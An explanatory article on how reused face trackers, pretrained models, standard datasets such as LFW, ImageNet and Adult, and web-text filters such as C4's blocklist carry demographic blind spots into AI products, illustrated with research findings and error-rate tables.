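# How reused code libraries and default datasets carry demographic blind spots into AI products

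## How AI products are built from ready-made parts

Companies and researchers usually assemble most of an artificial intelligence (AI) system from code libraries, trained models and datasets that other people have published, then add the parts specific to their product. This saves work, but it also means that one weak part can end up in many products. Some weaknesses affect only some people. A face detector, for example, may miss dark-skinned faces far more often than light-skinned ones and still score well in its maker's tests. A student project from 2015 is an early case that is small enough to examine in detail.

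### The Aspire Mirror

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who later founded the Algorithmic Justice League, built the Aspire Mirror for a course at the MIT Media Lab. As she describes in *Unmasking AI* (2023), she laid half-silvered glass over a laptop screen. The glass acted as a mirror where the screen was black and let bright images through, so she could see the tennis player Serena Williams's features on her own reflection. She added a webcam and a face-tracking library to make the image follow a moving head. A library is a package of code that other programmers have written for reuse, and she compares it to the precut planks people buy to build a fence instead of felling trees.

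The tracker did not find her face, even when she looked straight into the camera, but it did find a simple line drawing of a face on her palm. When she held up a white costume mask, a box marking a detected face appeared on the screen, and it disappeared when she took the mask off. In her essay on Google Arts & Culture, she gives a slightly milder account, in which the software had trouble tracking her face consistently but worked almost immediately for lighter-skinned colleagues. She gave the public demonstration with a lighter-skinned volunteer.

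Buolamwini lists the parts on the project's web page, *Aspire Mirror*. The face tracker was Beyond Reality Face NXT, other libraries picked colours out of photographs and handled animation, and the camera was an ordinary Logitech. She describes the tracker as open-source, which normally means that anyone may read, change and reuse the code, but she may be using the term loosely. The terms of a later version, in Tastenkunst's *Beyond Reality Face SDK*, let developers try the tracker for free but required a separate licence for commercial use. MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* also describes the tracker in her next project as commercial. Either way, she got a finished tracker that she could call from her own code.

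### Four layers

A product like this starts with a dataset, in this case pictures with and without faces, on which somebody trains a model. In a 2016 TED talk, Buolamwini explained that the developer supplies examples marked as a face or not a face, and over time the computer learns to detect new faces. The result is a pretrained model, one already trained on a large dataset and distributed for others to use or adapt. A programmer then wraps the model in a library, with a few commands for passing in camera frames and getting back the position of a face. The application, in this case the mirror, calls those commands.

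Buolamwini was working in the top layer, but she traces the failure to the bottom one. If the training pictures are not diverse, she argues, the model struggles with any face far from the usual pattern, and a white mask was closer to that pattern than her own face was. The layers in between matter too. According to the documentation of a later version of the software, Tastenkunst's *BRFv5*, a detector searches the whole picture for faces, and the tracker starts from the rectangles that the detector returns. If the 2015 version worked the same way, a face that the detector missed never reached the tracker.

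Some viewers of the talk wrote that the camera or physics was to blame, because dark skin reflects less light. Buolamwini replied that she and a lighter-skinned partner sat in the same office light during her demonstration, and that the software quickly found only her partner's face, although both were plainly visible in the video. Since a person can find both faces, the picture held enough information. This doesn't quite prove that the training pictures were the cause. A white mask also changes the contrast, and a detection method that relies heavily on contrast could fail in the same way whatever its training set. Either way, the fault was in the part she had downloaded, not in the code she wrote on top of it.

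The camera is also a ready-made part. Kodak's customers calibrated colour film against a standard card that originally showed a white woman, and the resulting pictures reproduced darker skin less well. According to Buolamwini, Kodak improved how its film showed browns only after furniture and chocolate companies complained, and digital cameras then inherited settings that favoured light skin. Philips designed its LDK cameras differently, with one chip for darker tones and another for lighter ones.

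### Why developers take what they are given

A component is any ready-made part of an AI system, such as a code library, a pretrained model, a dataset, or a filter that decides what goes into a dataset. A default is the component or setting that a developer gets without choosing one. People upstream make components, and people downstream build them into other systems. Before building a pretrained model into a system, developers often fine-tune it, which means they train it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Fine-tuning may or may not remove a bias the model already had.

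A developer can be both the upstream supplier and the downstream user, as Buolamwini in effect was when she reused the mirror's code in Upbeat Walls, an installation that let people paint a wall by moving their faces. The new work had the same problem as the mirror, and darker-skinned visitors struggled to paint while lighter-skinned visitors had no trouble. At an exhibition in 2016, she overheard a fair-skinned visitor say, "I didn't even imagine it wouldn't work for someone else."

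She had encountered the same problem years earlier with two robots. As an undergraduate at Georgia Tech, she programmed a robot called Simon to play peekaboo, but it only sometimes detected her face, so she finished the assignment with her white roommate's help. In 2011 she visited a start-up in Hong Kong whose healthcare robot, Autom, also struggled to detect her, which seemed to surprise its maker. In the Los Angeles Times' *She set out to build robots. She ended up exposing big tech* (2023), she recalls learning that the two teams had used "the same coding libraries". The mirror, about four years later, may have used a different library with a similar weakness.

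The maker's surprise matters because a demographic blind spot is a markedly higher error rate for one group of people that the system's makers have not noticed or measured. A developer who tests a borrowed component on whoever is in the room can easily end up with one. Even developers who notice a problem may not fix it. Buolamwini noticed the problem with Simon, but she handed in the assignment and assumed that somebody else would solve it.

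Professional developers have their own reasons to take the default. In *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025) point out that older face detectors are easy to install and maintain, and that newcomers may lean towards the ones in tutorials. They add that buyers of biometric systems generally do not ask how well the face detector works. The Python package for OpenCV, a free image-processing library that includes such a detector, has more than half a million downloads a day. Many of those downloads have nothing to do with faces, but the figure gives an idea of how far one default can spread.

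Pretrained models now circulate in much the same way. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted more than 2.6 million public models on the website Hugging Face in February 2026. Nobody can compare them all, but users can sort them by downloads or likes, and people are more likely to find and build on the models near the top. Of about 967,000 models that were at least six months old and above a minimum size, some 93% had fewer than two likes. Popular models tended to have longer descriptions and more code examples. None of the 31 features the researchers compared concerns error rates for different groups of people, so a model's rank is no evidence about those rates.

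Developers can load a pretrained model with a single line of code, such as `from_pretrained()`, and they tend to keep the model once they have picked it. In *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) followed 323 open-source projects through 4,988 releases. The projects changed their pretrained models in 406 of 2,814 release-to-release steps, about a third as often as they changed their code libraries, and mostly by adding models while keeping the old ones. The study covers only open-source projects, but if commercial products are similar, a model with a blind spot will probably remain through several rounds of ordinary maintenance.

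### Three faults that go by one name

People often blame failures like the mirror's on "biased data", a term that covers at least three faults. A fix for one can be useless for another.

A group is under-represented in a dataset when it has too few examples for a model to learn it as well as other groups, or for a test to measure the model's performance on it as reliably. This probably explains why Joy Buolamwini's Aspire Mirror had trouble detecting her face, given that some face datasets she later examined had more than 80% lighter-skinned faces. Adding more images of under-represented groups should help.

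A spurious correlation is a link in the training data between a group and an outcome that does not hold where the system is used. Buolamwini's essay on Google Arts & Culture gives the example of a hiring tool that Amazon built and scrapped. Amazon trained the tool on a decade of hiring data, and it ranked applicants lower if their applications included the word "women" or named particular women's colleges. It probably did so because past hiring decisions tied those words to rejection, although the words do not indicate who would do the job well. More records of the same kind would have strengthened the false link. A tester can find this fault by changing only the telltale word in an application and checking whether the applicant's rank changes.

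Stereotyped association is a different problem, in which the model pairs a group with a role or a trait. WFDD reported that, around the time of her 2023 book, Buolamwini described a test of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Requests for people in high-paying jobs produced overwhelmingly lighter-skinned men, while requests for drug dealers, terrorists or inmates typically produced darker-skinned men. The training data evidently included darker-skinned men, since the model could draw them. Testers also can't compute an ordinary error rate, because no single picture of an inmate is the correct one. They have to count who appears across many pictures and decide what the count should match, which is partly a question of values.

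A single component can have all three faults, and a developer who builds on it needs to ask the supplier a different question about each. A count of the people from each group in the dataset helps the developer detect under-representation but is little help in detecting the other two.

### How an average hides a group

Developers usually choose between components by their score on a benchmark, a standard dataset and measure for testing models. The score is normally a single average over all the test cases. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 cases, 95% from one group and 5% from another, and a model makes errors on 2% of the larger group's cases and 30% of the smaller group's.

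| Group | Cases | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 9,500 | 2% | 190 |
| Smaller | 500 | 30% | 150 |
| All | 10,000 | 3.4% | 340 |

The overall accuracy is 96.6%. Without the smaller group, the benchmark score would be 98%, so a failure rate fifteen times the larger group's lowers the score by only 1.4 points. The smaller group makes up 5% of the cases but accounts for 44% of the errors.

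The average also gives developers less reason to fix the smaller group's errors. Halving that group's error rate, from 30% to 15%, removes 75 errors, while halving the larger group's, from 2% to 1%, removes 95 and produces a better score. The 96.6% accuracy also applies only to the benchmark's own mix of people. If a product's users were split evenly between the two groups, the same model would be wrong 16% of the time.

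Reporting errors separately for each group, which researchers call disaggregated evaluation, solves the problem if the test includes enough people. If the test had 200 cases instead of 10,000, the smaller group would have ten. A model with a 30% error rate for that group would make at most one error in about 15% of such tests, and its developer could reasonably conclude that nothing was wrong.

Real benchmarks have been about this lopsided. MIT News reports that researchers at a large US technology company claimed more than 97% accuracy for a face-recognition system, on a test set that was more than 77% male and more than 83% white. Such a test set could hide a large blind spot, although its composition does not show that the system had one. If every error had fallen on the 17% or so who were not white, their error rate would have been around 18%, with the same overall accuracy. Buolamwini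 said that benchmarks can give "a false sense of progress".

### When a fault reaches the product

A fault in a component does not always show up in the products that use it. Cook and colleagues ran one of OpenCV's older face detectors on two sets of photographs of essentially the same group of about 620 volunteers. The detector missed 0.32% of faces in carefully posed, identity-document-style pictures. It missed 8.36% in pictures from an automated kiosk designed for busy travel checkpoints, where darker skin raised the chance of a miss. A newer detector, which developers can also run in OpenCV, missed no faces in either set. A company using the older detector could therefore see few failures in one product but turn away many people in another, and could avoid the problem by switching to the newer one.

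Whether a fault in a component reaches the product may depend on the pictures or recordings the product has to handle, on fine-tuning, on whether a second component or a member of staff steps in after a failure, and on who the users are. Any of these may stop the fault, so a skewed dataset does not prove that a product built with it will fail. When a product does fail, the cause may be the camera or the company's own code rather than a reused component. The most informative tests change one part and keep the rest fixed.

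## Which people the standard datasets leave out

Many pretrained models learn from the same few public datasets, and developers often test them on those datasets too. The datasets' creators seldom recorded who was in them, so outsiders have had to count, usually by judging people's sex and skin colour from photographs or by looking up where the photographs were taken. Their figures are estimates, but most of the gaps between groups are too wide for miscounting to explain.

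### Faces

Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of celebrity photographs, was for years the standard test of face recognition. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) identifies it as the test set behind the 97% accuracy claim mentioned earlier and cites an estimate that the dataset is 77.5% male and 83.5% white.

The two researchers also examined two newer datasets themselves. IJB-A, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology released in 2015, contains photographs of public figures and was supposed to be geographically diverse. Adience, from 2014, is a benchmark for guessing sex and age. One of the researchers chose each person's skin type from a single photograph, using dermatologists' six-point Fitzpatrick scale. They counted types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker.

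| Dataset | People labelled | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IJB-A | 500 | 4.4% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 59.4% |
| Adience | 2,194 | 7.4% | 6.4% | 44.6% | 41.6% |

IJB-A includes only 22 darker-skinned women, 4.4% of its subjects. One more error among them raises a system's error rate for the group by about 4.5 percentage points, so the benchmark could not have measured that rate precisely. Adience has slightly more women than men, but 86.2% of its people are lighter-skinned, an imbalance that a check of gender alone would have missed.

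The scale also distinguishes dark skin tones less finely than light ones. Three of its six types can apply to people perceived as white, which leaves three for everyone else.

### Objects and places

Researchers have used ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, to train and compare object-recognition models since 2009. Open Images, released in 2016, is a similar collection of about nine million pictures. In *No Classification without Representation*, Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) worked out the country of origin for some of the pictures in each collection. Of the ImageNet pictures they could place, about 45% came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. They could place roughly two million pictures in Open Images. More than 32% of these came from the United States and 60% from six countries in North America and Europe, while China supplied 1% and India 2%,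 though the two countries had more than a third of the world's people. The pictures without a known location may have a different mix, but it would have to be very different to bring China's and India's shares in line with their populations.

*Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) gives regional estimates for three more collections that researchers have used to test for bias. COCO is a large set of everyday scenes, MIAP is a part of Open Images with extra labels for the people in it, and FACET is a newer set that Meta built for fairness tests.

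| Share of pictures | COCO | MIAP | FACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Asia and Oceania | 11.4% | 14.3% | 36.2% |
| Europe | 34.2% | 36.2% | 49.8% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 3.1% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| North America | 48.3% | 42.8% | 7.7% |
| High-income economies | 89.1% | 87.5% | 54.0% |
| Low-income economies | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

FACET has far more pictures from Asia than the other two datasets. Africa has nearly a fifth of the world's people but supplies 3% or less of the pictures in each of the three. Neither version of Casual Conversations, a set of videos that Meta recorded for fairness tests with participants' consent, has any videos from Africa, and the whole first version comes from North America. Region is only a rough guide to who is in a picture, because a dataset filmed in the United States can include plenty of dark-skinned people. It will still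 have few images of everyday settings in other countries, such as Nigerian kitchens.

### How the skew gets in

Datasets can leave people out without anyone intending it. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers came to see careful hand annotation as slow and expensive and turned to collecting huge numbers of pictures from the web. What they got depended on who posts pictures there and what the collectors searched for.

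According to *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019), the makers of an image dataset typically start with a list of English nouns and search the web for pictures tagged with them, for example on the photo-sharing site Flickr. This search misses pictures tagged only in Hindi, and a garment or cooking pot with no English name doesn't get a category. Even when a word translates exactly, the pictures can differ, since an Indian wedding looks little like an American one. When the researchers ran the same Flickr searches in English and Hindi, the results were visibly different.

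Face datasets are also skewed by their reliance on celebrities. Researchers need several pictures of the same named person to test whether a system can recognise them, and these are easiest to find for celebrities. The dataset then has roughly the mix of people that the press photographs. That mix depends heavily on which public figures researchers choose. Buolamwini and Gebru also used public figures for their benchmark, but they chose members of parliament from countries with many women in parliament, and 44.6% of the people in the benchmark are women.

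Many collectors then run a face detector over the pictures and keep only the faces it finds. MegaFace, for instance, contains a million images selected this way from a Flickr collection. If the detector misses dark-skinned faces more often, those faces drop out of the dataset, and a detector later trained on it has fewer of them to learn from. IJB-A avoided this problem because its pictures were selected without a detector. It is still 79.6% lighter-skinned, so the list of names can produce a large skew even when no detector is used.

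### Why a benchmark with the same skew misses the problem

Developers often split one dataset at random into training and test sets, which then contain about the same mix of people. If a group is rare in the training set, the model may learn it badly, but the group is just as rare in the test set, so errors on it barely affect the average score. A second dataset doesn't help much if its makers scraped the web in the same way. Somebody has to build a test with a different mix of people to find the problem.

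*Gender Shades* is the best-known example. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. Three annotators labelled sex and skin type, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. In the resulting dataset, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, 46.4% of the people had darker skin. In April and May 2017, the researchers tested commercial services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company behind Face++ that predict a person's sex from a photograph. The portraits were easy test images because people faced the camera in reasonably steady light.

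| Error rate | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the benchmark but between 61% and 72% of the errors. For women with the darkest skin type, MIT News reports error rates above 46% in two of the systems, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

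With the mix of people in IJB-A, an older benchmark, the same error rates for each group would have given IBM an overall error of about 5% instead of 12%, and Microsoft about 2% instead of 6%. A company could therefore have reported 98% accuracy while misclassifying one in five darker-skinned women. These figures are only illustrative, because the photographs in IJB-A are less carefully posed and the services would probably have made more mistakes on them.

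The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, so picture quality could also have explained the difference in errors. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa separately, where the portraits were of good quality and the members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's service misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and no one else. The group included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the lack of errors on them is weaker evidence than it seems. But the service also made no errors on the darker-skinned men, and there were far more of them.

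The experiment is much better evidence that the gap existed than of what caused it. None of the companies said what data they had trained on. Skin colour alone can't explain the Face++ results, because that service did about equally well on darker and lighter men. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the training data may have lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting gender associated with darker skin. IBM's Ruchir Puri told MIT News that datasets have a large influence on this kind of model, and that IBM had a new, more balanced model trained on half a million images. But IBM had also changed the underlying neural network, so the improvement can't be credited to the data alone.

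### What the companies did next

All three companies named in the first study released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. They also tested two companies that the first study had not named. Amazon's service misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%, compared with overall error rates of 8.66% and 6.60%. The first study was already public, so both companies could have checked their products for the same fault. Public criticism of a named product seems to have worked better than general knowledge of the problem, though five companies are a small sample.

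The 2017 error rates are out of date. MIT News quotes a Quartz report that this research contributed to IBM's decision to end its facial recognition programme. In 2022, Microsoft announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that it would stop offering gender classification in its general face service, and gave existing customers until June 2023 to stop using it. It kept such features for some accessibility tools, including Seeing AI. Microsoft also said that poor images had caused some errors first attributed to unfairness, but acknowledged that poor images may be more common for some groups than for others.

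Similar gaps remain in computer vision generally. Tests on FHIBE, a benchmark that Xiang and colleagues published in 2025, found several known biases.

### Soap, spices and household income

A dataset can also leave people out by omitting their belongings. DeVries and colleagues tested this with Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from 264 homes in 54 countries, with an estimate of each household's monthly income. They ran pictures of 117 kinds of household item through the February 2019 versions of five commercial services, from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and through a sixth system trained only on public data. People then checked whether any of a system's first five answers matched the item.

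All six object-recognition systems were less accurate on photographs from poorer homes. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for households with incomes below $50 a month than for those above $3,500. It was about 15 points higher for photographs from the United States than for those from Somalia or Burkina Faso. For a photograph of soap in a Nepalese home with an income of $288 a month, the systems' guesses included cheese, bread and spam. The surroundings may have caused some errors, as with a toothbrush in a home that had no bathroom.

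Part of the gap between high-income and low-income homes may come from the labels. Dollar Street groups some pictures by what a thing is for, so a pot that keeps food cool can appear under "refrigerator", though a system that calls it a pot is arguably right. In *Culture Affordance Atlas*, Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) used AI models to compare the labels with the objects in the pictures and found a mismatch in about 38% of cases on average. They then described each item by its use, such as "object that provides a place to sleep" for a bed. With CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures to text, this narrowed the gap by a median of 6 percentage points but did not close it.

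Some household objects have no category in the standard datasets. Nwatu and colleagues took the 100 rarest objects in their relabelled version of Dollar Street, among them the calabash and the earthen pot, and looked for them in the category lists of popular datasets. ImageNet's 1,000 categories included 8 of them, and COCO's 80 included 2. Short lists will miss rare objects, and Open Images, with nearly 20,000 categories, had 61. Even so, 34 of the objects were missing from all seven datasets they checked. More photographs from poor households would not help a model name a calabash if the dataset has no label for one.

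Higher scores on ImageNet, the usual benchmark, have not closed the accuracy gap between regions. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 models, most of them ready-made from public libraries. As accuracy on ImageNet rose, accuracy on Dollar Street pictures from Europe rose almost twice as fast as accuracy on those from Africa. The gap between the two continents was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest, partly because a model that gets nearly everything wrong can't have a large gap. But the best CLIP model, from a family whose largest models were trained on two billion captioned pictures, still had a gap of 17 points. On GeoDE, another collection from around the world, the gaps were smaller, and progress on ImageNet did not predict whether they would grow or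 shrink.

A developer who chose the model with the highest ImageNet score would usually have picked a better model for African homes, but would have learned little about how much worse it did there than elsewhere. *STAMP* (2026), a study of how to predict a model's accuracy on unfamiliar pictures, reports a similar result from a sample of 1,600 Dollar Street images. Better models were more accurate for every income group, but their accuracy rose by more points on richer homes.

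### A few datasets, used everywhere

Most researchers use the same few datasets, so the same gaps can recur from product to product. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) examined dataset use from 2015 to 2020, in a sample of 43,140 papers according to Koch's 2023 summary, and found that research was concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets. It also found that a handful of prominent organisations had created a large share of the popular datasets, and that researchers increasingly borrowed some datasets for tasks other than the original one. Language research was an exception, with more new datasets made for particular tasks.

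*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) reports that the most popular 5% of computer-vision datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 95% combined. Among language datasets, the top 10% appeared in as many papers as the rest. *DataFinder* (2023), a paper on a tool for recommending datasets, reports that in every field, more than half of the papers that used a public dataset used at least one of the field's five most used datasets. Nearly half of the robotics papers used KITTI, which was recorded from a car driving in and around the German city of Karlsruhe.

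These counts cover research papers, and companies may behave differently, especially large ones with their own data. Smaller developers have good reason to do as researchers do. Shankar and colleagues point out that new datasets are expensive to make, so people use free ones, particularly where money is short. That includes developers in poorer countries, whose users are the least likely to be in the data. The same researchers asked people in Hyderabad, India, to find wedding pictures from their own communities, then ran the pictures through a publicly released model trained on ImageNet. The model often labelled the grooms as chain mail, a type of armour. The researchers don't blame ImageNet's creators, because they built the dataset as a research benchmark and others later adopted it for purposes it wasn't meant for.

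A shortage of datasets no longer explains why developers reuse the default ones. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, found 570,802 datasets on Hugging Face on 1 December 2025. But details such as region and language mostly come from the uploader, and many uploaders leave them out. Suitable datasets may well exist for a developer who wants pictures from West African homes, but they may be hard to find.

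### Withdrawn datasets that stay in use

Taking a bad dataset off the web doesn't remove the copies people already have. Xiang and colleagues compared 27 datasets of people that researchers had used in fairness tests. The creators of seven had already withdrawn them, mostly without stating a clear reason. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) explains that there is no standard way to withdraw a dataset, and that creators often don't tell people to stop using their existing copies.

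*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) examined nearly 1,000 papers that cited Labeled Faces in the Wild or one of two datasets withdrawn in 2019: Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M, a huge collection of celebrity photographs, and DukeMTMC, surveillance footage from a university campus. Researchers kept using both withdrawn datasets. Other people had made copies and cleaned-up versions under new names, and had published models trained on them. A developer who downloads such a model may never see the original dataset's name or learn that its creators withdrew it.

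The creators of Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures, withdrew it after an audit found offensive content. Longjohn and colleagues reproduce a notice on a popular dataset website that warns people not to use the collection. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two of the best-known benchmarks in computer vision, remained available even though they are labelled selections from Tiny Images. According to Paullada and colleagues, ImageNet's maintainers removed a large part of their dataset, rather than all of it, after critics found slurs among its labels for people.

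The complaints against these withdrawn datasets mostly concerned privacy, consent and offensive labels. Withdrawing a dataset does not fix under-representation in models already trained on it, and can make a blind spot harder to trace, because outsiders can no longer get an official copy of the data and count who was in it.

Corrections spread slowly too. The German Credit data, a table of bank customers that researchers use to practise predicting who will repay a loan, had the codes for eight of its variables mixed up or wrongly described. The documented code for owning a home, for example, actually meant renting. The statistician Ulrike Groemping traced the original papers and published a corrected version in 2019, but Longjohn and colleagues note that researchers have widely used the faulty version.

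### Datasets that come with the code

Some datasets are defaults because they come with a code library. For years, anyone who installed scikit-learn, a popular Python library for machine learning, could load a table of Boston house prices with the command `load_boston()`, and many tutorials used it. The table has 506 rows, one for each census tract, and comes from a 1978 study of air pollution and house prices by the economists David Harrison and Daniel Rubinfeld.

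One column in the Boston housing dataset is called B. Harrison and Rubinfeld calculated it as 1000 × (b − 0.63)², where b is the proportion of Black residents in the town. They assumed that prices would fall as that proportion rose from a low level, and would rise again where segregation was strong. The formula also hides the original figure, because a town that is about 31% Black and one that is about 95% Black both get a value of roughly 100. A student who trained a model on the whole table was using race and an assumption about segregation to predict house prices, and could easily have missed it. Adding more rows would not have fixed this, because the problem is in how the economists built the column.

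scikit-learn's developers attached a warning to the dataset in 2021 and removed it in version 1.2, at the end of 2022. They suggested other housing data instead, and included instructions for downloading the old table from its original source for anyone who wanted to teach or study the ethical problem. People can still get it, then, but no longer without meaning to.

The Adult dataset has been similarly reused in research on fairness itself. It contains 48,842 records from a 1994 US census survey, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) showed in *Retiring Adult* that the choice of threshold strongly affects results. About 76% of people earned less than $50,000, including 88% of Black people and 89% of women. A model that predicts "no" for everybody is therefore right about 76% of the time overall and 89% of the time for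 women. It is more accurate for women than for men, even though it fails to identify any of the women who earn more than $50,000.

The researchers recreated the dataset with actual incomes and found that moving the income threshold changed the size of the gaps between groups and how well methods for reducing them seemed to work. They proposed replacing Adult with newer, much larger census tables that cover several tasks and every US state. However, fairness toolkits such as Fairlearn and AIF360 still offer Adult through a ready-made loading function.

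Even when a dataset includes a group, researchers may remove it before testing. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, reviewed 280 experiments from 142 publications that used tables like these. Researchers commonly dropped small minorities while preparing the data or merged them into a larger category, often for convenience, since many fairness methods are simplest with exactly two groups to compare. In Adult, keeping only the white and Black records removes 2,395 people, including all 470 in the category for American Indians and Eskimos. Many of the papers also lacked a clear account of how the data was prepared, so readers can't tell which groups their reported error rates cover.

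## How automatic filters remove groups from training data

A group can be well represented on the web and still be missing from a dataset, because developers discard most of what they collect before training a model. They often start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It contains so much spam, computer code, pornography and repeated boilerplate that they need automatic filters to clean it.

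The filter is often itself a reused component. *Apertus* (2025), for example, describes an open language model trained on two web datasets that other people had filtered with the same classifier. If that classifier gives a group's writing low scores, both datasets will contain few of that group's pages.

### Word blocklists

The simplest filter is a list of banned words. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4, started as Common Crawl's pages from April 2019. Its filters removed very short pages and any page that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be in English. They then removed every page that contained even one word from a public list of "bad" words, originally meant to keep those words out of a search engine's suggestions. Developers later trained several well-known language models on C4, including T5.

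*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares C4 with a version made without the blocklist. The blocklist removed under 8% of the pages (30 million of 395 million) but about a fifth of the text, probably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word. In a sample of the removed pages, only 31% fell into largely sexual topics, and the other topics included medicine, science, law and politics. The blocklist was more likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of the removed pages and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual.

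They also estimated each page's dialect with a model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in white-aligned English. One reason may be that the list includes a slur that is much less offensive when Black speakers use it.

The dialect labels are not very reliable, though. For *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to read C4 pages that the same model had labelled as their dialect. They found recognisable features of it in 45% of the pages labelled with the least confidence, but in only 23% of those labelled with the most. Many of the other pages were lists of search terms and musicians' names, so the 42% partly measures the removal of text about rap. Still, the researchers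 counted 17 grammatical features of the dialect, such as leaving out "is" in "he running", and found that all of them were rarer in the version with the blocklist.

The same researchers found that African American English made up 0.11% of the pages without the blocklist and about 0.07% with it. The blocklist made the shortage worse, but most of the shortage came from the web itself or from earlier steps.

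### Quality and language classifiers

Other filters give each page a score. For GPT-3, its 2020 language model, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from ordinary web pages. The classifier uses the words and short phrases in a page to estimate the probability that the page belongs with the first group. OpenAI then kept high-scoring pages more often than low-scoring ones.

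In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this classifier and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. The differences were modest. Where local home values were twice as high, the average score was about one percentage point higher, and all the measured features of schools and their areas together explained only 14% of the variation. Topic mattered far more. An opinion piece about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than one about food. The classifier gave reliable and unreliable news sites similar scores, so its "quality" score mostly measured resemblance to the reference texts.

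These classifiers can also score text on features that have little to do with quality, such as length. Gururangan and colleagues found that longer opinion pieces scored higher, while *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) reports that a classifier trained on a different set of reference texts gave shorter texts higher scores.

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested ten quality and language filters on 10.3 million websites whose owners had described themselves on an "about" page. One language detector, CLD2, removed pages associated with East Asia 2.4 times as often as pages associated with Northern Europe, although another detector had already classified them all as probably English. Some pages mixed English with another language, but the detectors also mistook English text full of foreign names for another language. East Asian sites more often sold industrial equipment,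 a topic that scored badly everywhere, but pages from Asia still got the lowest language scores even after the researchers controlled for topic.

Pages by people in less prestigious jobs also scored slightly lower on quality. But the filters kept individuals' pages more often than organisations' pages, which surprised the researchers, and a country's economic output was not significantly related to its scores. These results suggest that filters don't always remove whoever has less power.

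Newer filters often use a language model's judgement. For FineWeb-Edu, a large dataset of educational web pages, the developers had a Llama 3 model rate sample pages and trained a smaller classifier on the ratings. *DAiSy* (2026) describes how the classifier scores each page from 0 to 5 and the dataset keeps those that score 3 or more. In Deas and colleagues' count, African American English made up about 0.03% of pages in a sample of FineWeb, the parent dataset, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, roughly a thirtyfold drop. Some of the drop is unsurprising, since the filter selects for teaching material and would also discard pages such as lists of rappers' names.

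The same researchers tested 16 filters on web pages and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English than white mainstream English. This evidence is weaker than it appears because they chose pages to which the dialect model gave a probability of at least 80%, the range where their own readers had most often disagreed with it.

The group that loses most also depends on the type of filter. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) looked up the people named in web pages from August 2024 and counted how many mentions each filter removed. They use "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western ones.

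| Mentions removed by | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| A hate-speech classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| A quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| A quality classifier based on pages popular on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

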